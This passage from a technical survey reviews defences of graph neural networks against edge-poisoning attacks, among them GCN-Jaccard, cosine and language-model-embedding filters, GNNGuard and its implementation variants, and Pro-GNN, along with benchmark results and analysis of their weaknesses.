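GCN-Jaccard deletes both false edges, but it cannot restore the edge to node 1582 because it examines only edges that are still in the graph. Node 200 ends up with at most two of its three original neighbours. This weakness matters less against early attacks, which mostly added edges, than it would against attacks that mainly delete them.

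### Results on 40 target nodes

Wu and colleagues chose 40 target nodes per graph, with much the same mix of confidently classified, uncertain and random nodes as in Entezari and colleagues' tests of GCN-SVD. They used four attacks and retrained the GCN after each. FGSM chooses changes using the gradient of the loss, while JSMA uses the gradient of the predicted class score. Their own attack, IG-JSMA, adds up gradients along a path between "no edge" and "edge" to estimate the effect of adding or removing an edge more accurately. The table shows the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly after each attack.

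| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, GCN-Jaccard | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, GCN-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | 0.050 | 0.775 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

Under Nettack, the number of correctly classified targets rose from one to 24 on Cora-ML and from one to 31 on Citeseer. With only 40 targets, differences of a few nodes between attacks mean little, but the improvement over the undefended GCN is clear.

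The defence only partly restored the classification margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. On Cora-ML, the average margin of the targeted nodes was 0.69 before Nettack, −0.84 after it, and 0.24 with the defence.

Accuracy on the clean graphs barely changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues left out runs with an accuracy of 75% or less on Cora-ML and 65% or less on Citeseer, which could hide an occasional bad result. However, Gu, Li and Chen also found small losses in *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022), of less than 0.1 points on Citeseer and Cora and 0.9 points on Cora-ML. When they instead deleted edges with low values in a low-rank approximation, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 4.9 points.

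The defence also takes little computation. Wu and colleagues' unoptimised Python code added 7.52 seconds to the training time on Cora-ML and 3.79 seconds on Citeseer. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of edges, and a program can score many edges in parallel.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0 keeps any false edge whose endpoints share even one word, and an attacker who knows the threshold can choose such edges deliberately. A higher threshold deletes more false edges but also more genuine ones.

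Gu and colleagues compared a fixed threshold with a rule that deletes a set percentage of the edges, starting with those between the least similar nodes. Both versions in the table below avoid isolating any node. The figures are the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML after Metattack.

| Edges changed by the attack | No defence | Fixed threshold | Set percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.17% | 85.43% | 84.85% |
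| 5% | 79.56% | 79.84% | 82.00% |
| 10% | 74.00% | 75.55% | 78.69% |
| 20% | 64.20% | 66.12% | 71.74% |
| 25% | 56.21% | 58.72% | 67.19% |

The fixed threshold gained at most 2.5 points, far less than GCN-Jaccard gained on individual targets in Wu and colleagues' tests. Many of Metattack's false edges probably join papers that share a few words. Deleting a set percentage of edges was much more effective against strong attacks, but it lost 1.3 points on the clean graph. A defender who doesn't know whether the graph has been attacked has to weigh that loss against the possible gain.

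Validation accuracy is only a partial guide to choosing the threshold. A global attack lowers it, so a threshold that removes false edges should raise it again. A targeted attack may affect only a few nodes, none of them in the validation set, and the threshold with the highest validation accuracy will then be one that deletes almost no edges.

The defender must also decide what to do with a node whose edges all fall below the threshold. If the rule deletes them all, the GCN classifies the node from its own features alone. This protects the node from false neighbours but loses any useful information from its genuine ones.

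Gu and colleagues also tested a stricter condition that keeps the whole graph connected. This removed nearly all the benefit. With a quarter of the edges changed, accuracy was 57.8% under either deletion rule. A connected graph of 2,810 nodes needs at least 2,809 edges, about a third of those in Cora-ML, and some of the edges that keep it connected may be false. As described, their procedure also prioritises keeping the least similar of the suspicious edges, which may have made the results worse.

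### Continuous features and cosine similarity

The Jaccard formula requires features that are either 0 or 1. Many datasets instead store a weight for each word, based on how often it occurs. Mujkanovic and colleagues first convert such features to 0 or 1, which discards the weights. The more common solution is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (xᵤ · xᵥ) / (‖xᵤ‖ ‖xᵥ‖)

Here xᵤ and xᵥ are the feature vectors of the two nodes. The numerator is their dot product, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. *GANI* (2022), a paper on attacks that insert new nodes, uses cosine similarity in its version of the defence on Cora-ML and Pubmed because those datasets have continuous features. GNNGuard also uses cosine similarity.

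For the two eight-word vectors above, the cosine similarity is 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58, compared with a Jaccard similarity of 0.4, so a threshold chosen for one measure cannot simply be reused for the other. The exception is a threshold of 0 with binary features. Both measures are then zero for the same pairs, so using either one deletes the same edges. This may be why Gu and colleagues obtained identical clean accuracies with the two measures on Citeseer and Cora.

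Neither formula can make up for poor features. Papers on the same subject may use different words, and unrelated papers may share common words. Gu and colleagues got much better results by comparing the class probabilities that a first model predicted for the two endpoints. With a quarter of the edges changed, a fixed threshold on this measure gave an accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 58.7% for Jaccard similarity. However, they chose the threshold for this dataset and warn that it would not suit others.

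### Filtering with language-model embeddings

A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a vector that represents the text's meaning rather than just its words. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) uses these embeddings both as node features and to filter edges. The filter deletes an edge if the cosine similarity of its two endpoints' embeddings is below a threshold.

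Ma and colleagues tested it on Cora, Pubmed and samples of two larger graphs whose nodes also have texts. The sample of ogbn-products contains 12,011 Amazon products, linked when customers buy them together. The sample of Tape-arxiv23 contains 13,167 computer science papers from 2023 or later, linked by citations. They included Tape-arxiv23 because the other three graphs were probably in the training data of language models.

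The table shows results for two embeddings. TAPE uses GPT-3.5 to write an explanation and suggest a class for each text, then a smaller language model to turn the text and the explanation into a vector. E5-Large is an embedding model with about 300 million parameters, which Ma and colleagues fine-tuned for each dataset. Metattack changed 20% of the edges, as did PGA, which concentrates on nodes whose predicted class is easy to change. DICE, which randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between them, changed 40%. Each figure is a GCN's accuracy on the whole test set, averaged over five runs.

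| Graph | Attack | TAPE, no filter | TAPE, filtered | E5-Large, no filter | E5-Large, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | None | 81.74% | – | 84.41% | – |
| | Metattack | 78.02% | 77.89% | 80.60% | 81.65% |
| | DICE | 70.82% | 71.68% | 76.31% | 77.26% |
| | PGA | 75.71% | 75.97% | 78.55% | 79.74% |
| Pubmed | None | 93.12% | – | 93.06% | – |
| | Metattack | 84.91% | 94.23% | 84.71% | 94.03% |
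| | DICE | 85.73% | 94.21% | 85.48% | 93.85% |
| | PGA | 92.82% | 94.20% | 92.84% | 94.15% |
| ogbn-products | None | 85.85% | – | 84.96% | – |
| | Metattack | 84.26% | 86.26% | 83.23% | 84.30% |
| | DICE | 81.03% | 84.87% | 79.83% | 83.65% |
| | PGA | 84.57% | 86.07% | 83.74% | 84.23% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | None | 74.47% | – | 73.08% | – |
| | Metattack | 71.33% | 74.90% | 70.04% | 73.09% |
| | DICE | 67.13% | 74.73% | 65.39% | 72.06% |
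| | PGA | 72.89% | 74.77% | 72.60% | 73.08% |

(For E5-Large on the clean Pubmed graph, the paper gives both 87.15% and 93.06%. The second figure is consistent with the drop it reports under PGA.)

The filter helped in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On Pubmed, it raised accuracy under Metattack by more than nine points, making it higher than on the clean, unfiltered graph. On Cora, it made little difference. Given the results on Tape-arxiv23, the benefit is unlikely to depend on the language models having seen the data before.

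However, much of the improvement over an ordinary GCN came from better node features rather than the filter. Under Metattack on Cora, a GCN with word features reached 74.60%. Replacing those features with E5-Large embeddings raised this to 80.60%, and filtering added another point. On Tape-arxiv23, the embeddings added 19 points and the filter added three. The two contributions were similar in size only on Pubmed.

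Even there, GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features, did almost as well without a filter. With TAPE embeddings, it reached 94.13% on the Pubmed graph after Metattack, compared with 94.23% for the filtered GCN. The filter may therefore help partly by making the GCN rely more on each node's own text. Ma and colleagues used only transfer attacks. They also did not test the same filter with word features, so their results do not show how much better embeddings are at identifying false edges.

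The threshold must be chosen with particular care when the node features are embeddings. Ma and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity of linked papers in the clean Pubmed graph was 0.40 with word features, 0.93 with embeddings from the language model E5-Large and 0.996 with those from ModernBert. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore delete many genuine edges with word features and probably almost none with ModernBert. After Metattack, the average fell to 0.88 with E5-Large but only to 0.995 with ModernBert, so a filter would have a much smaller difference in similarity to use. Ma and colleagues also report that more homophilous graphs typically need lower thresholds.

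These gains came from models trained on the graph they had to classify. In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that learn from other graphs and then classify a new one without further training. On Cora and Citeseer, they tried Jaccard filtering and GNNGuard against an attack that changed five edges per target. The defences did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, even on clean graphs.

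### Judging edges with a language model and adding new ones

*Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) proposes a method called LLM4RGNN. A language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on ratings from GPT-4, rates how closely the texts at the two ends of each edge are related, and the method deletes edges with low ratings. Unlike GCN-Jaccard, it can also add edges, using a small second network to find pairs of nodes that should be linked and adding the most promising ones.

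In a test on Cora, the language model removed 951 of the 1,053 false edges that Metattack had added. A GCN trained on the resulting graph reached 78.7% accuracy, and adding new edges raised this to 81.4%. On Citeseer, the new edges raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.1%. The second network added 9,878 edges to Cora, which originally had about 5,300, so much of the gain probably came from giving nodes additional similar neighbours rather than from restoring edges the attacker had deleted.

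When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, the language model found 96% of the false edges in a sample of ogbn-arXiv but only 57% in Pubmed. Rating edges with the model also takes far longer than comparing word lists. It took an average of 0.54 seconds per edge on Cora, so rating the original graph one edge at a time would take about 48 minutes.

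## Reweighting edges in every layer with GNNGuard

GNNGuard relies on the same assumption as GCN-Jaccard, that false edges tend to join dissimilar nodes, but it compares the nodes inside the GNN. Zhang and Zitnik designed it to be added to existing GNNs. It adjusts how much each message between nodes counts without changing the message's content.

### From similarities to edge weights

Before layer l, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity sᵤᵥ⁽ˡ⁾ of every pair of linked nodes u and v, using the representations hᵤ⁽ˡ⁾ and hᵥ⁽ˡ⁾ that enter the layer. The method then normalises the similarities within each neighbourhood and reserves a share for the node itself. Leaving out the layer index, the formulas are

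αᵤᵥ = (sᵤᵥ / Σ sᵤₓ) × nᵤ / (nᵤ + 1) for a neighbour v
αᵤᵤ = 1 / (nᵤ + 1) for the node itself

The sum runs over all neighbours x of u, and nᵤ is the number of neighbours whose similarity to u is not zero. The weights in a neighbourhood add up to 1. Each edge has two weights, αᵤᵥ and αᵥᵤ, which usually differ because u and v have different neighbours.

A learned pruning step then looks at both weights of the edge:

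pᵤᵥ = sigmoid([αᵤᵥ, αᵥᵤ] W)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and W holds two numbers that training is supposed to adjust. The new weight α̂ᵤᵥ is zero if pᵤᵥ is below a threshold P₀, which Zhang and Zitnik set to 0.5, and αᵤᵥ otherwise.

Deleting many edges between one layer and the next can make training unstable. GNNGuard therefore mixes the new weights with those of the previous layer, which Zhang and Zitnik call layer-wise graph memory:

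ωᵤᵥ⁽ˡ⁾ = β ωᵤᵥ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − β) α̂ᵤᵥ⁽ˡ⁾

The learned number β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old weight remains. The first layer has no earlier weights, so it uses α̂ᵤᵥ directly. In later layers, the memory reduces the effect of both reweighting and pruning. For example, if β is 0.5, an edge with a weight of 0.38 in the first layer still has a weight of 0.19 in the second, even if the pruning step removes it there.

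The network finally uses these weights to combine the messages:

hᵤ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = UPD(ωᵤᵤ hᵤ, AGG({ωᵤᵥ mᵤᵥ}))

Node v passes the message mᵤᵥ to node u. AGG combines the messages from all of u's neighbours, for example by adding them up, and UPD combines the result with u's own representation. Most GNNs have this form, so GNNGuard can be applied to many of them. In a GCN with GNNGuard, each layer has its own matrix of edge weights in place of the single matrix Â.

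### One node with three neighbours

Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05, and the third is false. The similarities add up to 1.45 and nᵤ is 3, so the first neighbour's weight is (0.8/1.45) × 3/4, or about 0.41. The table compares the weights at different stages with a plain average and with the result of removing the weakest edge before normalising.

| | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.6 | Similarity 0.05 | The node itself |
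|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GNNGuard before pruning | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Weakest edge pruned after normalising | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weakest edge removed before normalising | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.33 |

Normalisation alone cuts the false neighbour's share from 25% to under 3%, so pruning that edge afterwards changes little. The order of the two steps has more effect on the node's own weight. The paper's formulas prune after normalising, which leaves this weight at 0.25. If a program prunes the edge first, nᵤ falls to 2 and the weight rises to a third.

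### Where the formulas fall short

The false neighbour received little weight because the other two were much more similar to the node. Normalisation keeps only relative differences in similarity. If all three neighbours had a similarity of 0.05, each would get a weight of 0.25, as in a plain average. A node's only neighbour gets a weight of 0.5, however dissimilar the two are.

A false edge that gets through the first layer makes its endpoints look more alike in the second, so comparing them again does not always remove it. In the extreme case, two nodes are linked only to each other, and each takes half its new representation from itself and half from the other. If the layer simply averages with these weights, both nodes end up with the same representation, and their similarity in the second layer is 1.

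The pruning step cannot detect a low absolute similarity either, because it receives only the normalised weights. As printed, its formula also lacks a constant term. With P₀ = 0.5, an edge survives whenever w₁αᵤᵥ + w₂αᵥᵤ is at least zero, where w₁ and w₂ are the two numbers in W. If the weights α are positive, every edge survives when both numbers in W are positive, and none survives when both are negative. When the two numbers have opposite signs, whether an edge survives depends only on the ratio of αᵤᵥ to αᵥᵤ. Pruning edges with low weights requires a constant, so that the sum has to exceed some minimum.

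Continuous features cause a further problem because their cosine similarity can be negative. Similarities of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 add up to only 0.2, so the formula gives the neighbours weights of about 1.88, −1.50 and 0.38. A program has to remove negative similarities before it normalises.

### How the released code differs from the paper

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Zhang and Zitnik's code departs from these formulas. The code sets every similarity below 0.1 to zero before normalising. It also replaces each remaining weight with its exponential, disables the learned pruning, and leaves the calculation of similarities and weights out of back-propagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust the network during training. It then applies the GCN's usual scaling by degree.

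The table compares the paper and the original code with further variants in AutoGL (a library for automated machine learning on graphs), the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) and GreatX (another library with graph defences).

| | Paper | Original code | AutoGL | GRB | GreatX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off at 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by default |
| Exponential of the weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
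| Learned pruning | Yes | Disabled | Off by default | Off by default | None |
| Memory between layers | Yes | Yes | None | None | None |
| Separate weight for the node itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Off by default |
| Gradients pass through the similarities | Not ruled out | No | No | No | Yes |

The fixed cut-off repairs some weaknesses in the formulas. It removes negative similarities and can isolate a node whose neighbours are all dissimilar to it.

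The exponential, by contrast, makes the weights of the remaining edges more equal. A normalised weight lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and about 2.72. In the example with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05, the code removes the third edge. If the final scaling simply divides by the total, the other two neighbours and the node itself then get shares of 38%, 33% and 30%. If the false neighbour instead had a similarity of 0.15, it would pass the cut-off and get a share of 20%, compared with 7% under the paper's formula without pruning.

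The effect is stronger for nodes with many neighbours. Suppose a node has 20 neighbours whose similarities average 0.4 and range from 0.1 to 0.8. The normalised weights of the least and most similar neighbours are 0.0125 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 1.01 and 1.11, so the most similar neighbour counts only 9% more than the least similar. For such nodes, the released code is close to an ordinary GCN with some edges deleted.

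The first layer compares the original features, which do not change during training, so its cut-off always removes the same edges. GRB and AutoGL pass only the remaining edges to the second layer. In these versions, the first layer's cut-off amounts to cleaning the graph once before training, as GCN-Jaccard does, and only the second layer can remove different edges as the network learns.

Because back-propagation excludes the similarities, the network does not learn representations that would produce better edge weights. The weights change only as a side effect of learning to classify. An attacker who uses the code's gradients also gets no information about how changing an edge would affect the weights, which can make the defence look stronger than it is.

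### Reproducing GNNGuard

Anyone reproducing a published result needs to know which version produced it, because the name GNNGuard alone does not settle whether memory or learned pruning was active. Some settings are also easy to misread:

- In AutoGL, the training function leaves the reweighting off by default. Unless the user sets its attention option to true, the program trains an ordinary GCN.
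- Switching on learned pruning in GRB does not make the pruning learn. The code converts the pruning scores to a plain array before it uses them, so no gradient reaches the pruning weights and they keep their random starting values.
- AutoGL and GRB check whether the first node's similarity to itself is exactly 1 to decide how to handle self-links for the whole graph. If rounding makes the value slightly different, both skip the formula for the node's own weight for every node.

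How well a cut-off of 0.1 works also depends on the features. Ma and colleagues tested language-model embeddings on Pubmed that gave linked papers average similarities above 0.9. With embeddings like these, the cut-off would probably delete almost no edges, and the exponential would give the remaining edges nearly equal weights. You can check for this by counting the edges that each layer removes and comparing the largest and smallest remaining weights. If the code removes no edges and the weights are almost equal, it is providing little defence.

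### The original experiments

Zhang and Zitnik added GNNGuard to five GNNs: the GCN; GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; GIN, which adds up the neighbours' representations; JK-Net, which combines the outputs of several layers; and GraphSAINT, which trains on samples of the graph.

They tested these models on Cora, Citeseer and two other graphs. One was a smaller version of ogbn-arXiv, with 31,971 papers, 128 continuous features and 40 classes. The other, Disease Pathway, is a network of interactions between 22,552 human proteins, and the task is to predict which diseases a protein can cause. They turned this task into ten yes-or-no questions with balanced classes and averaged the results.

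All attacks were poisoning attacks. The direct version of Nettack had a budget equal to the target's degree. The influence version changed edges of five of the target's neighbours, with a budget for each neighbour equal to its degree. Metattack changed 20% of all edges. Zhang and Zitnik split the nodes into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and averaged five runs.

The table shows the accuracy of a GCN with each defence. The Nettack rows cover 40 target nodes, and the Metattack rows cover the whole test set.

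| Attack | Graph | No defence | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | Cora | 0.250 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.705 |
| | Citeseer | 0.175 | 0.615 | 0.435 | 0.720 |
| | ogbn-arXiv | 0.235 | 0.370 | 0.305 | 0.425 |
| | Disease Pathway | 0.215 | 0.395 | 0.340 | 0.430 |
| Nettack, influence | Cora | 0.410 | 0.425 | 0.520 | 0.665 |
| | Citeseer | 0.435 | 0.615 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
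| | ogbn-arXiv | 0.545 | 0.445 | 0.615 | 0.725 |
| | Disease Pathway | 0.475 | 0.460 | 0.550 | 0.655 |
| Metattack | Cora | 0.578 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| | Citeseer | 0.601 | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.681 |
| | ogbn-arXiv | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| | Disease Pathway | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.513 | 0.539 |

GNNGuard has the highest accuracy in every row. Under direct attack on Cora, it is 18 points ahead of GCN-Jaccard and 23 ahead of GCN-SVD, but its lead over the better of the two is only 5.5 points on ogbn-arXiv and 3.5 on Disease Pathway. Each Nettack figure summarises 200 classifications (40 targets in each of five runs), so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

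On Disease Pathway, the accuracy of 43% after a direct attack is below the 50% that guessing would achieve on balanced yes-or-no questions. GNNGuard reduced the damage, but accuracy on the attacked proteins also stayed below 50% for the other four GNNs.

Zhang and Zitnik report an average improvement of 15.3% over existing defences, but this figure matches only their results for direct attacks. In those tests, GNNGuard beat the best rival by an average of 15.3 percentage points across 20 combinations of GNN and graph. The rivals included a third defence, RobustGCN. The same calculation gives about nine points for influence attacks and 1.8 points for Metattack. Zhang and Zitnik state that GNNGuard beat the other defences in 19 of the 20 Metattack comparisons, but their table shows 17. GCN-Jaccard's filter did better than GNNGuard with JK-Net on Cora and with GraphSAINT on Disease Pathway,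 and two other defences did slightly better with GAT on ogbn-arXiv.

A GNN that already weights its neighbours may still need a defence. GAT learns its attention weights from the poisoned graph, and nothing in its training makes it give less weight to dissimilar neighbours. After the direct attack, undefended GAT's accuracy on the Cora targets was 24.5%, about the same as the GCN's 25.0%. Adding GNNGuard raised GAT's accuracy to 62.5%.

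It is less clear how much of GNNGuard's lead over GCN-Jaccard comes from repeating the comparison in every layer. At a threshold of 0, GCN-Jaccard keeps any edge whose endpoints share a word. GNNGuard's code is stricter. For example, it deletes the edge between two papers that contain 18 vocabulary words each and share one, because their cosine similarity is 1/18, or about 0.06. Zhang and Zitnik followed the original authors' guidelines for the other defences and did not report GCN-Jaccard with a stricter threshold. A fair test would compare GNNGuard with a single round of deletion that uses the same similarity measure and cut-off.

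### The "no attack" figures cover different nodes

Zhang and Zitnik report an accuracy of 0.826 for the GCN on Cora without an attack. GNNGuard reaches 0.705 after a direct attack, which suggests that the defence recovers most of the lost accuracy. Zhang and Zitnik conclude that it restores performance to a level comparable to that without an attack.

The two numbers cover different nodes. The "No Attack" values, including 0.826, match those in the paper's separate table of accuracy on clean graphs. The Nettack figures cover only the 40 targets, which Zhang and Zitnik chose from nodes that were classified correctly before the attack, so accuracy on these targets would have been close to 100% on the clean graph. An accuracy of 70.5% means that the attack still succeeded on about 30% of them, a much larger loss than the 12-point difference between the two numbers.

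This mismatch also explains why some accuracies are higher under attack. JK-Net with GNNGuard reached 86.5% after an influence attack on Citeseer, compared with its "No Attack" accuracy of 72.4%, because the targets were easier to classify than the average test node.

The choice of targets affects all the Nettack rows. Zhang and Zitnik used the same mix as Entezari and colleagues, and Ngo and colleagues warn that this mix may contain too few high-degree nodes. But all the defences in a row were tested on the same kind of targets, so their ranking is more reliable than the absolute figures.

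For Metattack, the results can be compared with the "No Attack" column because both are measured on the test set. On Cora, the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 82.6% to 57.8%, and GNNGuard raised it to 71.4%, recovering a little more than half of the loss.

### Stronger attacks and clean graphs

GNNGuard's benefit grew with the strength of the global attack. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora as Metattack changes more edges.

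| Edges changed | No defence | GNNGuard | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.716 | 0.749 | 3.3 |
| 15% | 0.651 | 0.739 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 0.578 | 0.714 | 13.6 |
| 25% | 0.531 | 0.729 | 19.8 |

Against the weakest attack, which changed 5% of the edges, the defence made almost no difference. Its accuracy was already about four points below the 81.7% it reached on the clean graph. As the share of changed edges rose from 10% to 25%, its accuracy fell only two points further, while the undefended GCN lost more than 18. The slight rise between 20% and 25% is probably due to chance.

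Accuracy should stay steady like this if the model removes most false edges and relies more on each node's own features. However, the series includes no other defence, so it cannot show how much of the gain is specific to GNNGuard. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Zitnik's paper raised this point and also asked for an attack designed against GNNGuard itself. Mujkanovic and colleagues later built such attacks and found the defence much less robust than reported.

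GNNGuard had little effect on accuracy on clean graphs. It changed the GCN's accuracy from 82.6% to 81.7% on Cora, from 72.1% to 71.6% on Citeseer, from 66.7% to 68.3% on ogbn-arXiv and from 68.2% to 68.1% on Disease Pathway. Across all five GNNs and four graphs, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.6. GCN-SVD did much worse, losing 16 points on a clean Cora graph in Zhang and Ma's tests. A defender who doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the graph therefore risks little by using GNNGuard, provided that linked nodes tend to have similar features. For graphs where they don't, Zhang and Zitnik propose comparing the nodes' positions in the graph instead.

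In one example from ogbn-arXiv, a GIN trained on the clean graph correctly classified a paper about a computer network architecture as Internet technology, with a confidence of 0.536. Nettack then added four false citations linking it to papers on artificial intelligence, and the retrained GIN classified it as artificial intelligence, with a confidence of 0.201. With GNNGuard, the GIN trained on the same attacked graph chose the correct class again, with a confidence of 0.489.

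### Pruning matters more than memory

Zhang and Zitnik tested which parts of GNNGuard contribute to the defence by removing pruning or memory and repeating the direct Nettack attack on ogbn-arXiv.

| Model | Full GNNGuard | Without memory | Without pruning | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 42.5% | 40.5% | 35.0% | 23.5% |
| GAT | 52.0% | 47.5% | 31.5% | 21.0% |
| GIN | 64.0% | 61.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% |
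| JK-Net | 63.5% | 62.5% | 56.5% | 33.5% |
| GraphSAINT | 37.5% | 36.0% | 30.5% | 24.5% |

Without pruning, GNNGuard improved accuracy over the undefended models by 15 points on average, and pruning added another 10. Memory added only 2.4 points. A difference of that size could be chance for any single model, but accuracy was higher with memory in all five. Zhang and Zitnik also report that results varied less between runs with memory.

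The released code disables learned pruning and uses the fixed cut-off, so the gain attributed to pruning in the table may come from the cut-off. A reviewer of Zhang and Zitnik's paper suggested that memory might be unnecessary without pruning, since it is meant to smooth the changes that pruning causes, but no column of the table removes both pruning and memory. Another reviewer asked whether learning β works better than setting it in advance and what values it takes on different graphs, which the published paper does not report.

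GNNGuard's memory component is the easiest part to leave out of an implementation. Pruning needs more care, and on a new graph it is sensible to test several cut-offs, including no cut-off, before adding anything more complicated.

### Running cost

In principle, GNNGuard needs little computation because it only compares nodes that share an edge. With E edges and representations of length D, one layer needs a number of operations proportional to D × E, and the memory it keeps between layers adds operations proportional to E. Zhang and Zitnik conclude that its running time is of the same order as that of the GNN itself.

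In the first layer, D is the number of original features, which can exceed the number of edges, E. Citeseer has 3,703 features and only 3,668 edges, although the GNNGuard paper describes D as much smaller than E. On Cora, comparing 1,433 features across 5,069 edges takes about 7.3 million multiplications if the program does not skip zeros. The second layer compares only 16 numbers per node and needs about 81,000 multiplications. Since the original features never change, a program can compute the first layer's similarities once and reuse them throughout training.

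The implementations in AutoGL and GRB do far more work than this, because they compute the similarity of every pair of nodes and then pick out the pairs that share an edge. For the ogbn-arXiv sample, which has 31,971 nodes and only 71,669 edges, this creates a table of about a billion entries that takes roughly 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. For the full ogbn-arXiv graph, the table would take 115 gigabytes, as much as the dense matrix in GCN-SVD. Both also copy the representations to the main processor for the comparison and repeat the calculation before every layer, each time the network runs.

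GreatX avoids the large table by comparing only the endpoints of existing edges. EGNNGuard, a simplified version of the defence, is also designed for larger graphs. According to *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023), EGNNGuard uses a plain threshold to remove edges between dissimilar neighbours. That paper tested GNNGuard and EGNNGuard against its own attack, which inserts new nodes into the graph. In most cases, accuracy was lower with these defences than with an ordinary GCN.

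*EvenNet* (2022), which proposes a different kind of GNN, reports that GNNGuard could not run on ogbn-arXiv because its memory use grew with the square of the number of nodes. The GCN version of EGNNGuard did run, but each pass through the training data took about 4.7 times as long as with an undefended GCN.

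## Learning the cleaned graph instead of fixing a rule

GCN-SVD, GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard do not directly learn which edges help classification. The first two clean the graph before the GCN uses any labels, and GNNGuard's released code does not use classification errors to correct the edge weights.

Each filter also relies on one kind of evidence. GCN-SVD rebuilds the adjacency matrix without using the node features. GCN-Jaccard compares the features of an edge's two endpoints without using the rest of the graph, so it deletes a citation between two papers with no words in common even if they share ten neighbours. Neither method can use strong evidence of one kind to offset weak evidence of the other.

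In *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) proposed Pro-GNN, which addresses both problems. It replaces the adjacency matrix A with a matrix S of edge weights between 0 and 1, and learns S together with the GCN.

### What Pro-GNN minimises

Pro-GNN looks for the S and the GCN weights that make this sum as small as possible:

‖A − S‖²_F + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖_* + λF(S) + γL

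The five terms measure different things:

- ‖A − S‖²_F is the squared Frobenius distance between S and the observed graph. It keeps the learned graph close to the one the defender received.
- ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Minimising it makes the graph sparse.
- ‖S‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Minimising it lowers the rank.
- F(S) = ½ Σ Sᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖² adds up the feature differences across all edges, where xᵢ is the feature vector of node i and dᵢ its degree in S. Heavy edges between dissimilar nodes make it large.
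- L is the GCN's error on the labelled nodes when it uses S as its graph.

The coefficients α, β, λ and γ set how much each property counts. An edge between dissimilar nodes can therefore remain if removing it would raise the other terms by more than it lowers F(S).

Jin and colleagues based the low-rank term on a test in which Metattack raised the rank of the adjacency matrix and enlarged its singular values. Removing the false edges from the attacked graph lowered the rank faster than removing genuine ones.

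### The update loop

Pro-GNN starts with S equal to A and random GCN weights, then repeats these steps:

1. Move S a small step of size η in the direction that lowers the closeness, feature and classification terms.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of S, subtract ηβ from every singular value, and set any negative result to zero.
3. Reduce the absolute value of every entry of S by ηα, again stopping at zero.
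4. Average S with its transpose to make it symmetric, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Train the GCN for a few steps with S held fixed.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate because the nuclear norm and the sum of absolute values are not differentiable everywhere. Step 2 of Pro-GNN lowers every singular value by the same amount, so the small ones become zero and the large ones shrink, whereas the truncation in GCN-SVD keeps the r largest at full size.

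The graph with two groups of four nodes shows what step 3 adds. With the attacker's false edge, its singular values were 4.30, 3.79, 0.79 and 0.70. Subtracting 0.8 from each removes the last two and leaves the false entry at 0.37. As with truncation, the target gets weak links to the other three members of the wrong group, each with a weight of 0.16. Subtracting 0.2 from every entry then deletes these three links and cuts the false one to 0.17, while the target's links to the other members of its own group keep a weight of about 0.61. The wrong group's share of the target's row falls from 20% to 6.5%, whereas truncation alone barely changed it. In practice, Pro-GNN takes much smaller steps over many rounds.

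### What joint learning gains

The table shows accuracy, averaged over ten runs, after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. "GCN without edges" classifies each node from its own features alone. PoliticalBlogs has no features, so Jin and colleagues left out the feature term there and could not run GCN-Jaccard.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GCN without edges | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
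| Cora | 47.5% | 60.8% | 52.1% | 62.1% | 69.7% |
| Citeseer | 56.9% | 59.9% | 57.2% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| PoliticalBlogs | 49.2% | – | 48.7% | 51.8% | 63.2% |
| Pubmed | 75.5% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 84.1% | 86.8% |

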